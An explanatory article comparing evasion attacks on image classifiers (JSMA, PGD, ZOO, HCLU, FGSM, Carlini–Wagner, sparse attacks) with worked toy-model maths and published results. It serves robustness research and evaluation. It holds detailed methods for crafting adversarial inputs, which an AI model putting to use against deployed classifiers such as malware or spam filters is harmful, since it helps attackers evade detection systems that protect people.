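# Four Evasion Attacks Compared: Saliency Maps (JSMA), Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), Zeroth-Order Optimisation (ZOO) and High Confidence with Low Uncertainty (HCLU)

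## What is an evasion attack, and what does it need to find an adversarial input?

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacker does not alter the model or its training data, unlike in a poisoning attack, where the tampering happens before or during training. The change is usually small enough that a person would still recognise the original. In one early demonstration, Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered a picture of a vehicle so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a neural network labelled it an ostrich.

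NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces evasion attacks back to work in 1988 and to two groups that fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004. Research took off after 2013, when Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's independently showed how to search for adversarial examples with gradients. Many of the resulting attacks have been used only in the laboratory. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by running any optimisation. The mathematical attacks are therefore useful mostly for estimating how far a model is from failing.

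Four evasion attacks search for adversarial inputs in different ways. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few well-chosen features (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps inside a fixed limit, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the strongest attack based on gradients alone. The zeroth-order optimisation attack needs only queries to the model (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *ZOO*). The high-confidence low-uncertainty attack (HCLU) looks for wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence and low uncertainty (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018, *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*). Each attack needs a signal about which direction leads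 towards a wrong answer and a rule about how far the input may move.

### How a classifier turns an input into a prediction

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a class. For an image the features are pixel intensities, commonly rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A model with only three features and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand and still contains everything an attack needs. It computes one score per class:

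Z_B = 2x1 + 0.5x2 − x3 − 0.5

Z_A = −Z_B

These raw scores are the logits, and the model picks the class with the larger logit. For the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.6), Z_B = 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.45 and Z_A = 0.45. The margin Z_B − Z_A is −0.9, so the model predicts A. An attacker who wants B has to raise the margin above zero.

Most classifiers convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Here the probability of A is e^0.45 / (e^0.45 + e^−0.45), or about 0.71, and the probability of B is about 0.29. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. With two classes, the margin alone determines both probabilities.

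The loss measures how badly the model does on an input whose true label is known. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. If the true class is A, the loss here is −ln 0.71, about 0.34. Training adjusts the model's weights (the 2, 0.5 and −1 above) to lower the loss on fixed data. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise the loss.

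The attacker uses the input gradient to decide how to adjust the input. This gradient lists, for each feature, the rate at which some output changes as that feature increases. The toy margin is 4x1 + x2 − 2x3 − 1, so its gradient is (4, 1, −2). Raising x1 increases the margin in B's favour fastest, lowering x3 does so half as fast, and raising x2 a quarter as fast. The gradient of the loss points the same way but is scaled by the probability of B, which gives roughly (1.16, 0.29, −0.58). Backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight gradients in training, can also compute input gradients.

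The toy model is linear, so its margin has the same gradient at every input, which makes it easier to attack than a deep network. In a deep network the gradient changes with the input, so a direction that works well at the starting point may work poorly a short distance away.

### Goal, access and limit

We can judge an attack as strong or weak only under a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

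An evasion attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore reports three figures for a targeted attack: one for a random wrong class, one for the easiest and one for the hardest. With two classes, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong class. Some attackers benefit from errors in only one direction. For example, a malware author gains when a scanner classifies a malicious program as harmless, but not when it flags a harmless program as malicious.

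Attackers have different levels of access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute gradients exactly. (NIST's definition also includes the training data, but the attack of Papernot and colleagues, for one, doesn't need it.) In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and NIST divides these attacks by the kind of output. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees a probability or logit for every class; in a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. In the toy model, raising x1 from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers the probability of A from 0.711 to 0.703. An attacker who can read scores learns that x1 is worth raising, while one who sees only labels gets "A" both times and learns almost nothing.

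An attacker can also work indirectly, through a transfer attack, by building a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it and hoping that the result also fools the real target. Carlini and colleagues still recommend white-box testing as the default for anyone proposing a defence. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows its design.

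The limit keeps the problem from becoming trivial, since an attacker free to replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7 has shown nothing. Most work measures the size of a change δ with one of three norms:

- L0 counts the features that changed.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

A second constraint, whatever the norm, is that the altered input must remain valid. For features scaled to [0, 1], this means each feature must stay within that range, which is called a box constraint. This can rule out some attacks. In the toy model, changing x2 alone can never produce a B, because the margin is still −0.4 even when x2 is at its maximum of 1.

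A change δ to the toy input shifts the margin by 4δ1 + δ2 − 2δ3, the inner product of the gradient with δ. For a given length of δ, this shift is largest when δ points along the gradient, where it equals the length of the gradient times the length of δ. The gradient has length √(16 + 1 + 4) = √21, about 4.58, and the margin has to rise by 0.9 to reach the boundary where the prediction flips. The smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary therefore has length 0.9/√21, about 0.196. This change is (0.171, 0.043, −0.086), and it leads to the point (0.371, 0.543, 0.514), well inside the valid range. Any step past the boundary, however small, makes the prediction B. DeepFool, an attack that Carlini and Wagner describe, applies this calculation to real networks. It treats the network as if it were linear, steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats until the class changes.

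The best change is different under the other norms. If the norm counts altered features, raising x1 by 0.225 is enough by itself. If it measures the largest single change, the attacker does best to move each of the three features by 0.9/7, or about 0.129, in the direction that helps the attack.

| Change that reaches the boundary | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.225, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
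| (0.171, 0.043, −0.086) | 3 | 0.196 | 0.171 |
| (0.129, 0.129, −0.129) | 3 | 0.223 | 0.129 |

Every row is the best, or tied for the best, in one column and worse than another row in a different column. An attack built for one norm therefore tends to score poorly in another. Researchers can also measure the same norm differently. Papernot and colleagues count each colour channel of a pixel as a separate feature, while Carlini and Wagner count the pixel once, so the same altered image can have an L0 size of 3 or 1.

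None of the norms measures what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. For malware, the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend them by arguing that a model which fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. However, a model that withstands those small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

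### Largest damage or smallest change

An attacker can use a norm in two ways. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort gradient-based attacks accordingly. A fixed-budget attack takes a limit ε as given and looks for the most damaging input within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]^d

Here L is the loss, y the true class and d the number of features. A minimum-norm attack makes misclassification the requirement and size the thing to minimise:

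minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the predicted class of x + δ not being y, and x + δ in [0, 1]^d

A more damaging attack generally needs a larger change to the input. The smallest successful change lands just across the boundary, where the model's confidence in the wrong answer is lowest. In the toy model, the minimum-norm solution under L2 is the point at distance 0.196, where A and B have nearly equal probabilities. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.3 would continue in the same direction to the limit of its budget, where the model would give B a probability of about 0.62.

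The standard scores are computed from d(x), the size of the successful change that an attack finds for input x. The success rate at budget ε is the share of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly, which is one minus the success rate. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, because an input that the model already gets wrong counts as a success with d(x) = 0. Some papers instead attack only inputs that the model first classifies correctly, and then the success rate and robust accuracy no longer add up to one.

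Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve that starts at ordinary accuracy and falls. A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve from a single run, because the distances d(x) determine which inputs the attack can defeat at each ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives this as its main argument for such attacks. A fixed-budget attack usually needs a separate run for each ε. The curve is useful because the ranking of defences can change with ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked published defences while varying ε around the value used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, all ten models moved by at least two places under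 L∞.

All these numbers depend on how well the attack searches. If an attack finds an adversarial change of size 0.3, the smallest such change is no larger than 0.3, but the search may have missed a smaller one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. As Scionis and colleagues point out, a high figure may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

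### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest fixed-budget attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted version uses the loss for the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In both versions, the step has L∞ size ε, and the attacker clips any feature that leaves the valid range.

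In the toy model the signs are (+, +, −), and a step of size ε raises the margin by 4ε + ε + 2ε = 7ε. With ε = 0.1 the margin goes from −0.9 to −0.2 and the attack fails. With ε = 0.15 it reaches +0.15, and the model gives B a probability of 0.54. There are eight ways to move the three features up or down by 0.15, and only this one changes the prediction, so the attack depends on getting all three signs right.

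Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain adversarial examples. If the model has n features and weights of average magnitude m, the FGSM step shifts its output by εmn, which grows with the number of features even though no single feature moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its average inner product with any weight vector is zero. An attacker can therefore make tiny changes to hundreds or thousands of pixels in an image so that their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, despite their nonlinear parts, behave linearly enough for this to work on them too.

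The first results supported them. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a logistic regression model that separates 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the full pixel range is a large change, but according to the paper, MNIST images are nearly black and white and people can still read the altered ones without difficulty. On a photograph from ImageNet, ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the classification given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

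FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the L∞ budget raises the loss more. The toy model is equivalent to a logistic regression, so this result applies to it. For a deep network, the single step is only an approximation, and Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast and does not guarantee the smallest possible change. PGD repeats the step many times, correcting the input after each one to keep it within the budget.

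### The Carlini–Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner started from the minimum-norm problem in its targeted form: find the smallest δ for which the model assigns x + δ to a chosen class t. An optimiser that follows gradients cannot handle that requirement directly, because the predicted class jumps from one value to another and gives no hint of progress in between. They replaced it with a penalty that falls smoothly as the attack gets closer to success. In the L2 version the attacker minimises

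‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with x + δ in [0, 1]^n

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. While it is positive, the attack has not yet succeeded. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the two logits are equal, so moving further only makes the change to the input larger, and the search stops at the boundary. With κ above zero, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit is higher by κ, which produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger change.

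In the toy model, with B as the target and c large enough, the solution has length (0.9 + κ)/√21. For κ = 0, the length is 0.196, as before, and B has a probability of 0.5. The length rises to 0.306 and the probability to 0.62 for κ = 0.5, and to 0.633 and 0.88 for κ = 2. Attackers choose a large κ when they want to fool a second model they cannot inspect, because a larger lead for the target class is more likely to persist despite the differences between the models.

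The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the squared length. If c is too small, the search stops short of the boundary, because going further would add more to the squared length than it would take off the weighted penalty. In the toy model with κ = 0, this happens whenever c is below about 0.086. If c is too large, the penalty dominates early in the search, and the optimiser reaches misclassification with a larger change than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger changes. They therefore searched for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of bisection with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, which takes far more computation than FGSM.

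The form of the penalty mattered too. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on MNIST with randomly chosen targets. The logit difference succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the most common choice in earlier work, also succeeded every time but needed an average change of 4.35. They attributed this to the difficulty of choosing c, because with cross-entropy the balance between the two terms shifts so much during the search that no single value works throughout. Three of the penalties based on probabilities instead of logits succeeded on only 44 to 55% of the images.

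Carlini and Wagner used a change of variables to meet the box constraint, which keeps each altered feature between 0 and 1. The optimiser works on an unrestricted number w for each feature, and the attack sets the altered feature to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range. Each pixel in a stored image must also take one of 256 values. Rounding to these values can undo a very small change, so Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes and adjusted single pixels where necessary.

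FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack are still used. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, used both as baselines, with FGSM budgets from 0.01 to 0.15 and Carlini–Wagner κ values from 0 to 20. Later attacks also build on these methods. ZOO minimises a version of the Carlini–Wagner objective using estimated gradients, and HCLU, like Carlini–Wagner, looks for the smallest L2 change that meets a condition on the model's output.

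### Where the four attacks differ

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), includes JSMA, PGD, ZOO and HCLU, so they are easy to run side by side. The results are harder to interpret because the attacks' inventors had different attackers and models in mind. The table gives the settings from the original papers, but later users have adapted several of the attacks, for example by using PGD with the L2 norm. HCLU's first target was a Gaussian process classifier, a smooth probabilistic model that outputs an uncertainty with each prediction.

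| Attack | Main paper | Access needed | Norm | Goal | Models first attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Papernot and colleagues | Structure and weights | L0 | Targeted | LeNet, a small neural network for handwritten digits (MNIST) |
| PGD | Mądry and colleagues | Structure and weights | L∞, fixed budget | Untargeted | Neural networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| ZOO | Chen and colleagues | Output scores for every class | L2 | Targeted or untargeted | Neural networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
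| HCLU | Grosse and colleagues | The model's confidence and uncertainty at any input | L2 | The other of two classes | Gaussian process classifiers for spam and for pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) |

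## How does the Jacobian-based saliency map attack choose which features to change?

JSMA usually pushes each feature it changes all the way to its maximum or minimum to keep the number of changed features low, which makes the changes large in L2 and L∞. There are about 10^57 ways to pick 32 pixels from a 784-pixel image, far too many to try, so JSMA chooses features greedily. It makes the change that looks best at the moment, recalculates and repeats.

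### The algorithm

The attacker supplies the input x, the target class t, a step θ and a limit Υ on how many features may change. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input, which contains the derivative of every class output F_j with respect to every feature x_i.
2. Use these derivatives to give each feature a score, called its saliency, that estimates how much changing it would help the target class.
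3. Add θ to the feature with the highest score, and clip the result to the valid range.

The rounds continue until the model predicts t or the number of changed features reaches Υ. The algorithm stops considering a feature once it reaches its maximum or minimum, and it never undoes a change.

FGSM uses only one derivative per feature, that of the loss. The Jacobian has one per feature for each class, or 7,840 for a ten-class MNIST model, so the attacker can tell which classes' scores a change would raise and which it would lower. Papernot and colleagues illustrate the use of derivatives with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. When the first input is 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative peaks sharply in that region and is small when either input is near 0, so the attacker can use it to find where a small change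 will have a large effect.

If the attacker wants to increase features (θ > 0), the saliency of feature i is

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if ∂F_t/∂x_i < 0 or Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i > 0

S(x, t)[i] = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i| otherwise

The first line rejects any feature whose increase would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. The second line ranks the remaining features by the product of the two effects. For decreasing features (θ < 0), both inequalities flip:

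S(x, t)[i] = 0 if ∂F_t/∂x_i > 0 or Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i < 0

S(x, t)[i] = |∂F_t/∂x_i| · Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i otherwise

JSMA needs one round to fool the toy model from the previous section. The input is (0.2, 0.5, 0.6), the target is B, and the derivatives of the logits are (2, 0.5, −1) for B and (−2, −0.5, 1) for A. In the increasing version, x1 scores 2 × 2 = 4, x2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and x3 scores 0 because raising it would lower B's logit. With θ = 1, clipping leaves x1 at 1. The margin becomes 4 + 0.5 − 1.2 − 1 = 2.3, and the model predicts B with a probability of 0.91. JSMA raised x1 by 0.8, although 0.225 would have been enough to reach the boundary. Under L0, either change counts as one changed feature. The decreasing version also succeeds in one round. Only x3 is eligible, and lowering it to 0 gives a margin of 0.3.

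### Pairs of pixels, and logits instead of probabilities

When attacking images, Papernot and colleagues score pairs of pixels because they found that very few single pixels satisfy both conditions. For each pair, they add the two pixels' derivatives, apply the conditions to the sums, and change both pixels of the best pair.

In their example, the first pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a combined derivative of 0.1 for the other classes. The map rejects it because of the 0.1, although it would be an excellent pixel to change. The second pixel has a target derivative of −0.5 and a combined derivative of −6, and is rejected because of the −0.5. Each pixel makes up for a minor flaw in the other, so their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both conditions and give a score of about 26.6. However, the attack can then only change features two at a time. On the toy model the best pair is x1 and x2, with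 a score of 6.25, so the pair version changes two features when changing one would be enough.

The second adjustment was to differentiate the logits instead of the softmax probabilities, which gave Papernot and colleagues better results. The MNIST network typically gives the predicted digit a probability of about 0.99 and the others less than a millionth. The derivative of a probability is proportional to the probability itself, so it can be tiny at the start of an attack and grow enormously later. Probabilities also sum to one, so when the target's rises, the combined probability of the others must fall by the same amount. This makes the second condition redundant, and the score is just the square of the target's derivative. Logits can all rise together, so the second condition matters when they are used.

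Later experiments disagree about whether logits or probabilities work better. With random target classes, Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 56 pixel changes with logits and 45 with probabilities on MNIST, but 58 with logits and 110 with probabilities on CIFAR-10. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, counted only the easiest target for each image and found that probabilities required far fewer changes on both datasets, 17.9 instead of 52.0 on MNIST and 15.5 instead of 42.2 on CIFAR-10. However, probabilities fail almost completely against defensive distillation, a training method that drives the softmax derivatives towards zero.

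### The MNIST experiments

The main test used LeNet, which classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and attacked every image once for each of the nine wrong digits, 270,000 attacks in total. They set θ to 1 and Υ to 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 rounds, or 112 changed pixels. The attack reached the target digit 97.10% of the time. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784, and each image took less than a second. The success rate was nearly the same on all three sets, so it made little difference whether the network had trained on an image.

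The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets to produce, and 0, 8 and 9 were among the easiest. This makes sense because the attack can only add ink, and a 1 has very little. Papernot and colleagues could roughly predict which combinations of source and target digits would be hard from the share of pixel pairs with zero saliency at the start of the attack.

Decreasing pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attacks with an average change of 3.62%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink also removes information the network needs to recognise the target. A simpler factor is that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves fewer pixels to darken. Wiyatno and Xu succeeded on every MNIST image by decreasing pixels when they set no limit on the number of changes and used the easiest target for each image. They needed 16.9 changes on average, slightly fewer than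 when increasing pixels. The lower success rate in the 9,000 attacks therefore seems to come from the harder targets and the limit on changes.

Papernot and colleagues also showed digits to people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. People named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They were right about 90% of the time when up to 14.29% of the pixels had been changed, and 71% of the time when more had been changed. When the attack changed each pixel's intensity by 0.7 or less instead of the full 1, people did as well as they did on the originals.

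The paper concludes that people cannot perceive the changes, but the questions tested only whether people could still read the digit. A person can easily read a 4 covered in white specks and still see the specks. The paper also reports that the altered images always had larger differences between neighbouring pixels than the originals, so a simple check could have caught them.

The 97% figure also depends on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), Combey, Loison and colleagues ran JSMA with the same limit on another LeNet. The attack reached the target only 87.34% of the time on the test images, with 44.6 changes on average. This network had a similar test accuracy to the original but fitted its training images more closely (99.98% correct, against 98.93%). On a second, less accurate LeNet, the attack reached the target 96.7% of the time.

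### The cost of the pair search

Scoring one pair takes only a few additions and a multiplication, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. An MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs. A CIFAR-10 image, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features, has about 4.7 million. The Inception v3 network for ImageNet takes images of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 features, which make about 36 billion pairs. That is 342 times as many features as MNIST and about 117,000 times as many pairs, and JSMA has to search them again in every round. (Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2^36, or about 69 billion, which counts each pair in both orders.)

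Carlini and Wagner therefore could not run JSMA on ImageNet, even after speeding up a public implementation 50-fold. Searching single pixels instead would have been computationally feasible, but it lowered the success rate so sharply that they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image.

### Removing pixels instead of adding them

The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner starts with every pixel allowed to change and removes pixels from that set, whereas JSMA starts with an empty set and adds pixels. Each round runs their L2 attack on the pixels that are still allowed to change, producing an adversarial change δ. For each pixel, the attack multiplies δ by the gradient of its penalty at the altered image to estimate how much that pixel contributed to the success. It then permanently restores the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value. The rounds end when the L2 attack can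 no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. Removing the pixel with the smallest change instead is simpler, but it resulted in 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

Running a full optimisation in every round would be slow, so each round starts from the previous round's solution. This made the attack 2 to 10 times slower than the accelerated JSMA. The table gives the average number of pixels changed when the target class is random:

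| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA with logits | 56 | 58 | No successes |
| JSMA with probabilities | 45 | 110 | No successes |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 16 | 13 | 410 |

All the attacks in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 columns succeeded every time. The JSMA figures for MNIST are higher than the 32 pixels in the original paper, partly because Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the number of changes, so hard cases count towards the average instead of being excluded as failures. The gap between JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack was wider for the hardest target of each image, where the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 and JSMA changed 150 or 240. The 410 pixels on ImageNet are less than 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for the 16 pixels on MNIST.

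Papernot and colleagues also started JSMA from a completely black image and found that it drew recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, which suggested that the saliency map had located the features that define a digit. When Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their attack, none of the results looked like digits. This changes how we should read the original experiments, because it shows that the network would assign the target class to an image with much less than a digit in it, and that JSMA was changing the image more than necessary.

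### Variants that repair the saliency map

JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class and to decide in advance whether to increase or decrease features. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements. Their non-targeted version lowers the output of the true class and stops once the model predicts any other class. In each round, their Maximal JSMA scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, then makes the change with the highest score. It also records past changes so that it does not keep making and undoing the same ones.

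Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels on average on MNIST, compared with 17.9 for the original increasing version. It changed more pixels than the original on Fashion-MNIST (18.8 compared with 17.5) and CIFAR-10 (19.1 compared with 15.5). However, Wiyatno and Xu let the original attack try every target and counted only the best result, which takes nine runs on a ten-class problem, while Maximal JSMA needs only one.

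With smaller steps of 0.1 and no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.5, Maximal JSMA changed about twice as many pixels on MNIST (31.5 instead of 14.9), but the L2 size of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71. On CIFAR-10, the L2 size fell by three quarters, from 2.16 to 0.54, while the attack changed only a third more pixels. Full-size steps are therefore a poor choice for an attacker who cares about anything other than L0, the number of pixels changed.

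Combey and colleagues found a flaw in the formula. Its sum over the other classes gives them all equal weight, even those with almost no probability. Suppose there are ten classes and the target has a probability of 0.49, its main rival 0.5, a third class 0.01 and the other seven practically zero. Raising a certain pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 1 and the rival's at a rate of 2, leaves the third class's unchanged, and lowers each of the other seven at a rate of 1. The original map adds the other classes' rates to get 2 − 7 = −5 and gives the pixel a score of 5. But lowering those seven logits barely changes the probabilities, and the rival's logit rises faster than the target's, so raising the pixel makes the target less likely.

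The exact rate of change of the target's log-probability is

∂ log F_t/∂x_i = (1 − F_t) · ∂Z_t/∂x_i − Σ_{j≠t} F_j · ∂Z_j/∂x_i

Weighted JSMA therefore multiplies each other class's derivative by that class's probability F_j before summing. If the target's derivative is positive and the weighted sum is negative, a small enough step must raise the target's probability. In the example, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the map rejects the pixel.

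Taylor JSMA adds a second correction. A pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, yet changing it costs as much in L0 as changing a black pixel. Taylor JSMA multiplies each derivative by the room that the pixel has left, 1 − x_i, so that the score reflects the effect of the whole change instead of the effect per unit. Combey and colleagues compared the three attacks on test images, with at most 56 rounds each:

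| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST features changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

Both corrections add a few multiplications, but the attacks finish sooner because they need fewer rounds. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA and 2,797 with Taylor JSMA. This advantage disappears when the attacker processes 1,000 images together, because the batch takes as long as its slowest image.

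The corrected versions come close to the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack and run much faster. Combey and colleagues attacked 1,000 images of German traffic signs, counting any wrong class as a success. A weighted version of Maximal JSMA succeeded on 99.4% of the images, changed 15.5 features on average, and took under two hours. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 97.8%, changed 13.6 features on average, and took three days. The gap in features changed was larger on CIFAR-10 with chosen target classes, where Carlini–Wagner changed about 25 and Taylor JSMA about 37.

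Training a model on adversarial examples from the attack makes it only slightly more resistant. When Combey and colleagues added 20,000 adversarial images to the MNIST training set, JSMA's success rate fell from 87% to between 76 and 78%. Taylor JSMA still succeeded 85 to 92% of the time.

None of these variants gets rid of the pair search, so they are no easier to run on large images.

### Sparse attacks since JSMA

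Newer attacks avoid the search by changing all the features at once and then discarding most of the changes. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the L0 count, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation:

Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A feature that changes by 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, almost a full count, while one that changes by 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack divides the sum by the number of features, adds a loss that is zero once the model is wrong, and minimises the total. After each gradient step, it resets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. It raises τ to remove more changes if the image is currently adversarial, and lowers τ to allow some back if it isn't. The attack keeps the adversarial image with the fewest changed features.

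The attack needs the threshold to keep the number of changed features small. On one CIFAR-10 model, it changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 features with the threshold, compared with about 3,070 without it, most of them by tiny amounts.

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 models, and it practically always succeeded when it could change enough features. It changed a median of 5 features on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and also 5 on an undefended ImageNet network, where JSMA cannot run. Networks trained to resist attacks required more changes, up to 32 on CIFAR-10 and 23 on ImageNet. The attack took about 0.7 seconds per image on the undefended CIFAR-10 network.

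The paper doesn't include JSMA, so σ-zero can be compared with it only roughly. The closest available figures are for JSMA against the easiest target, where Wiyatno and Xu reported 15.5 changes and Carlini and Wagner reported 20 to 25. These would make σ-zero three to five times sparser on CIFAR-10, but the networks differ, and the σ-zero figure is a median that counts images the network already misclassified as zero changes.

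*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives more direct evidence against greedy selection. It tests JSMA's assumption that gradients can predict the effect of changing one pixel completely. A gradient describes very small changes, but moving a pixel from black to white is a large one, so the prediction error can be as large as the curvature of the model's output allows. The researchers stopped searches partway through, changed single pixels and compared the predicted effect on the margin with the real one. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, and slightly negative on the standard CIFAR-10 network.

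Gradients predicted the effect of restoring a changed pixel better than the effect of changing a new one. On the five ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and real effect was 0.43 to 0.65 for restoring a pixel and only 0.06 to 0.12 for changing one. This may partly explain why the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the gradient to choose which pixels to restore, finds much sparser changes than JSMA, which uses it to choose which pixels to change.

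These measurements led to an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS). It starts with a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It draws the new pixels at random but favours those with high gradient scores, and it follows the scores more closely when choosing which pixels to drop. The sign of the gradient determines whether each colour channel of a new pixel is set to its maximum or minimum. GRS then runs the model on the changed image and keeps the swap only if the loss has improved.

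The paper compares GRS with σ-zero, with sparse-AutoAttack (a combination of three attacks that is the current standard for this kind of test) and with GreedyPixel. GreedyPixel is the nearest of these to JSMA. It ranks the pixels by saliency on the original image and changes them in that order, without recalculating the ranking as JSMA does. The table shows the percentage of images that undefended networks still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

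| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1 | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| σ-zero | 26.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| GRS | 6.0 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 5.7 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

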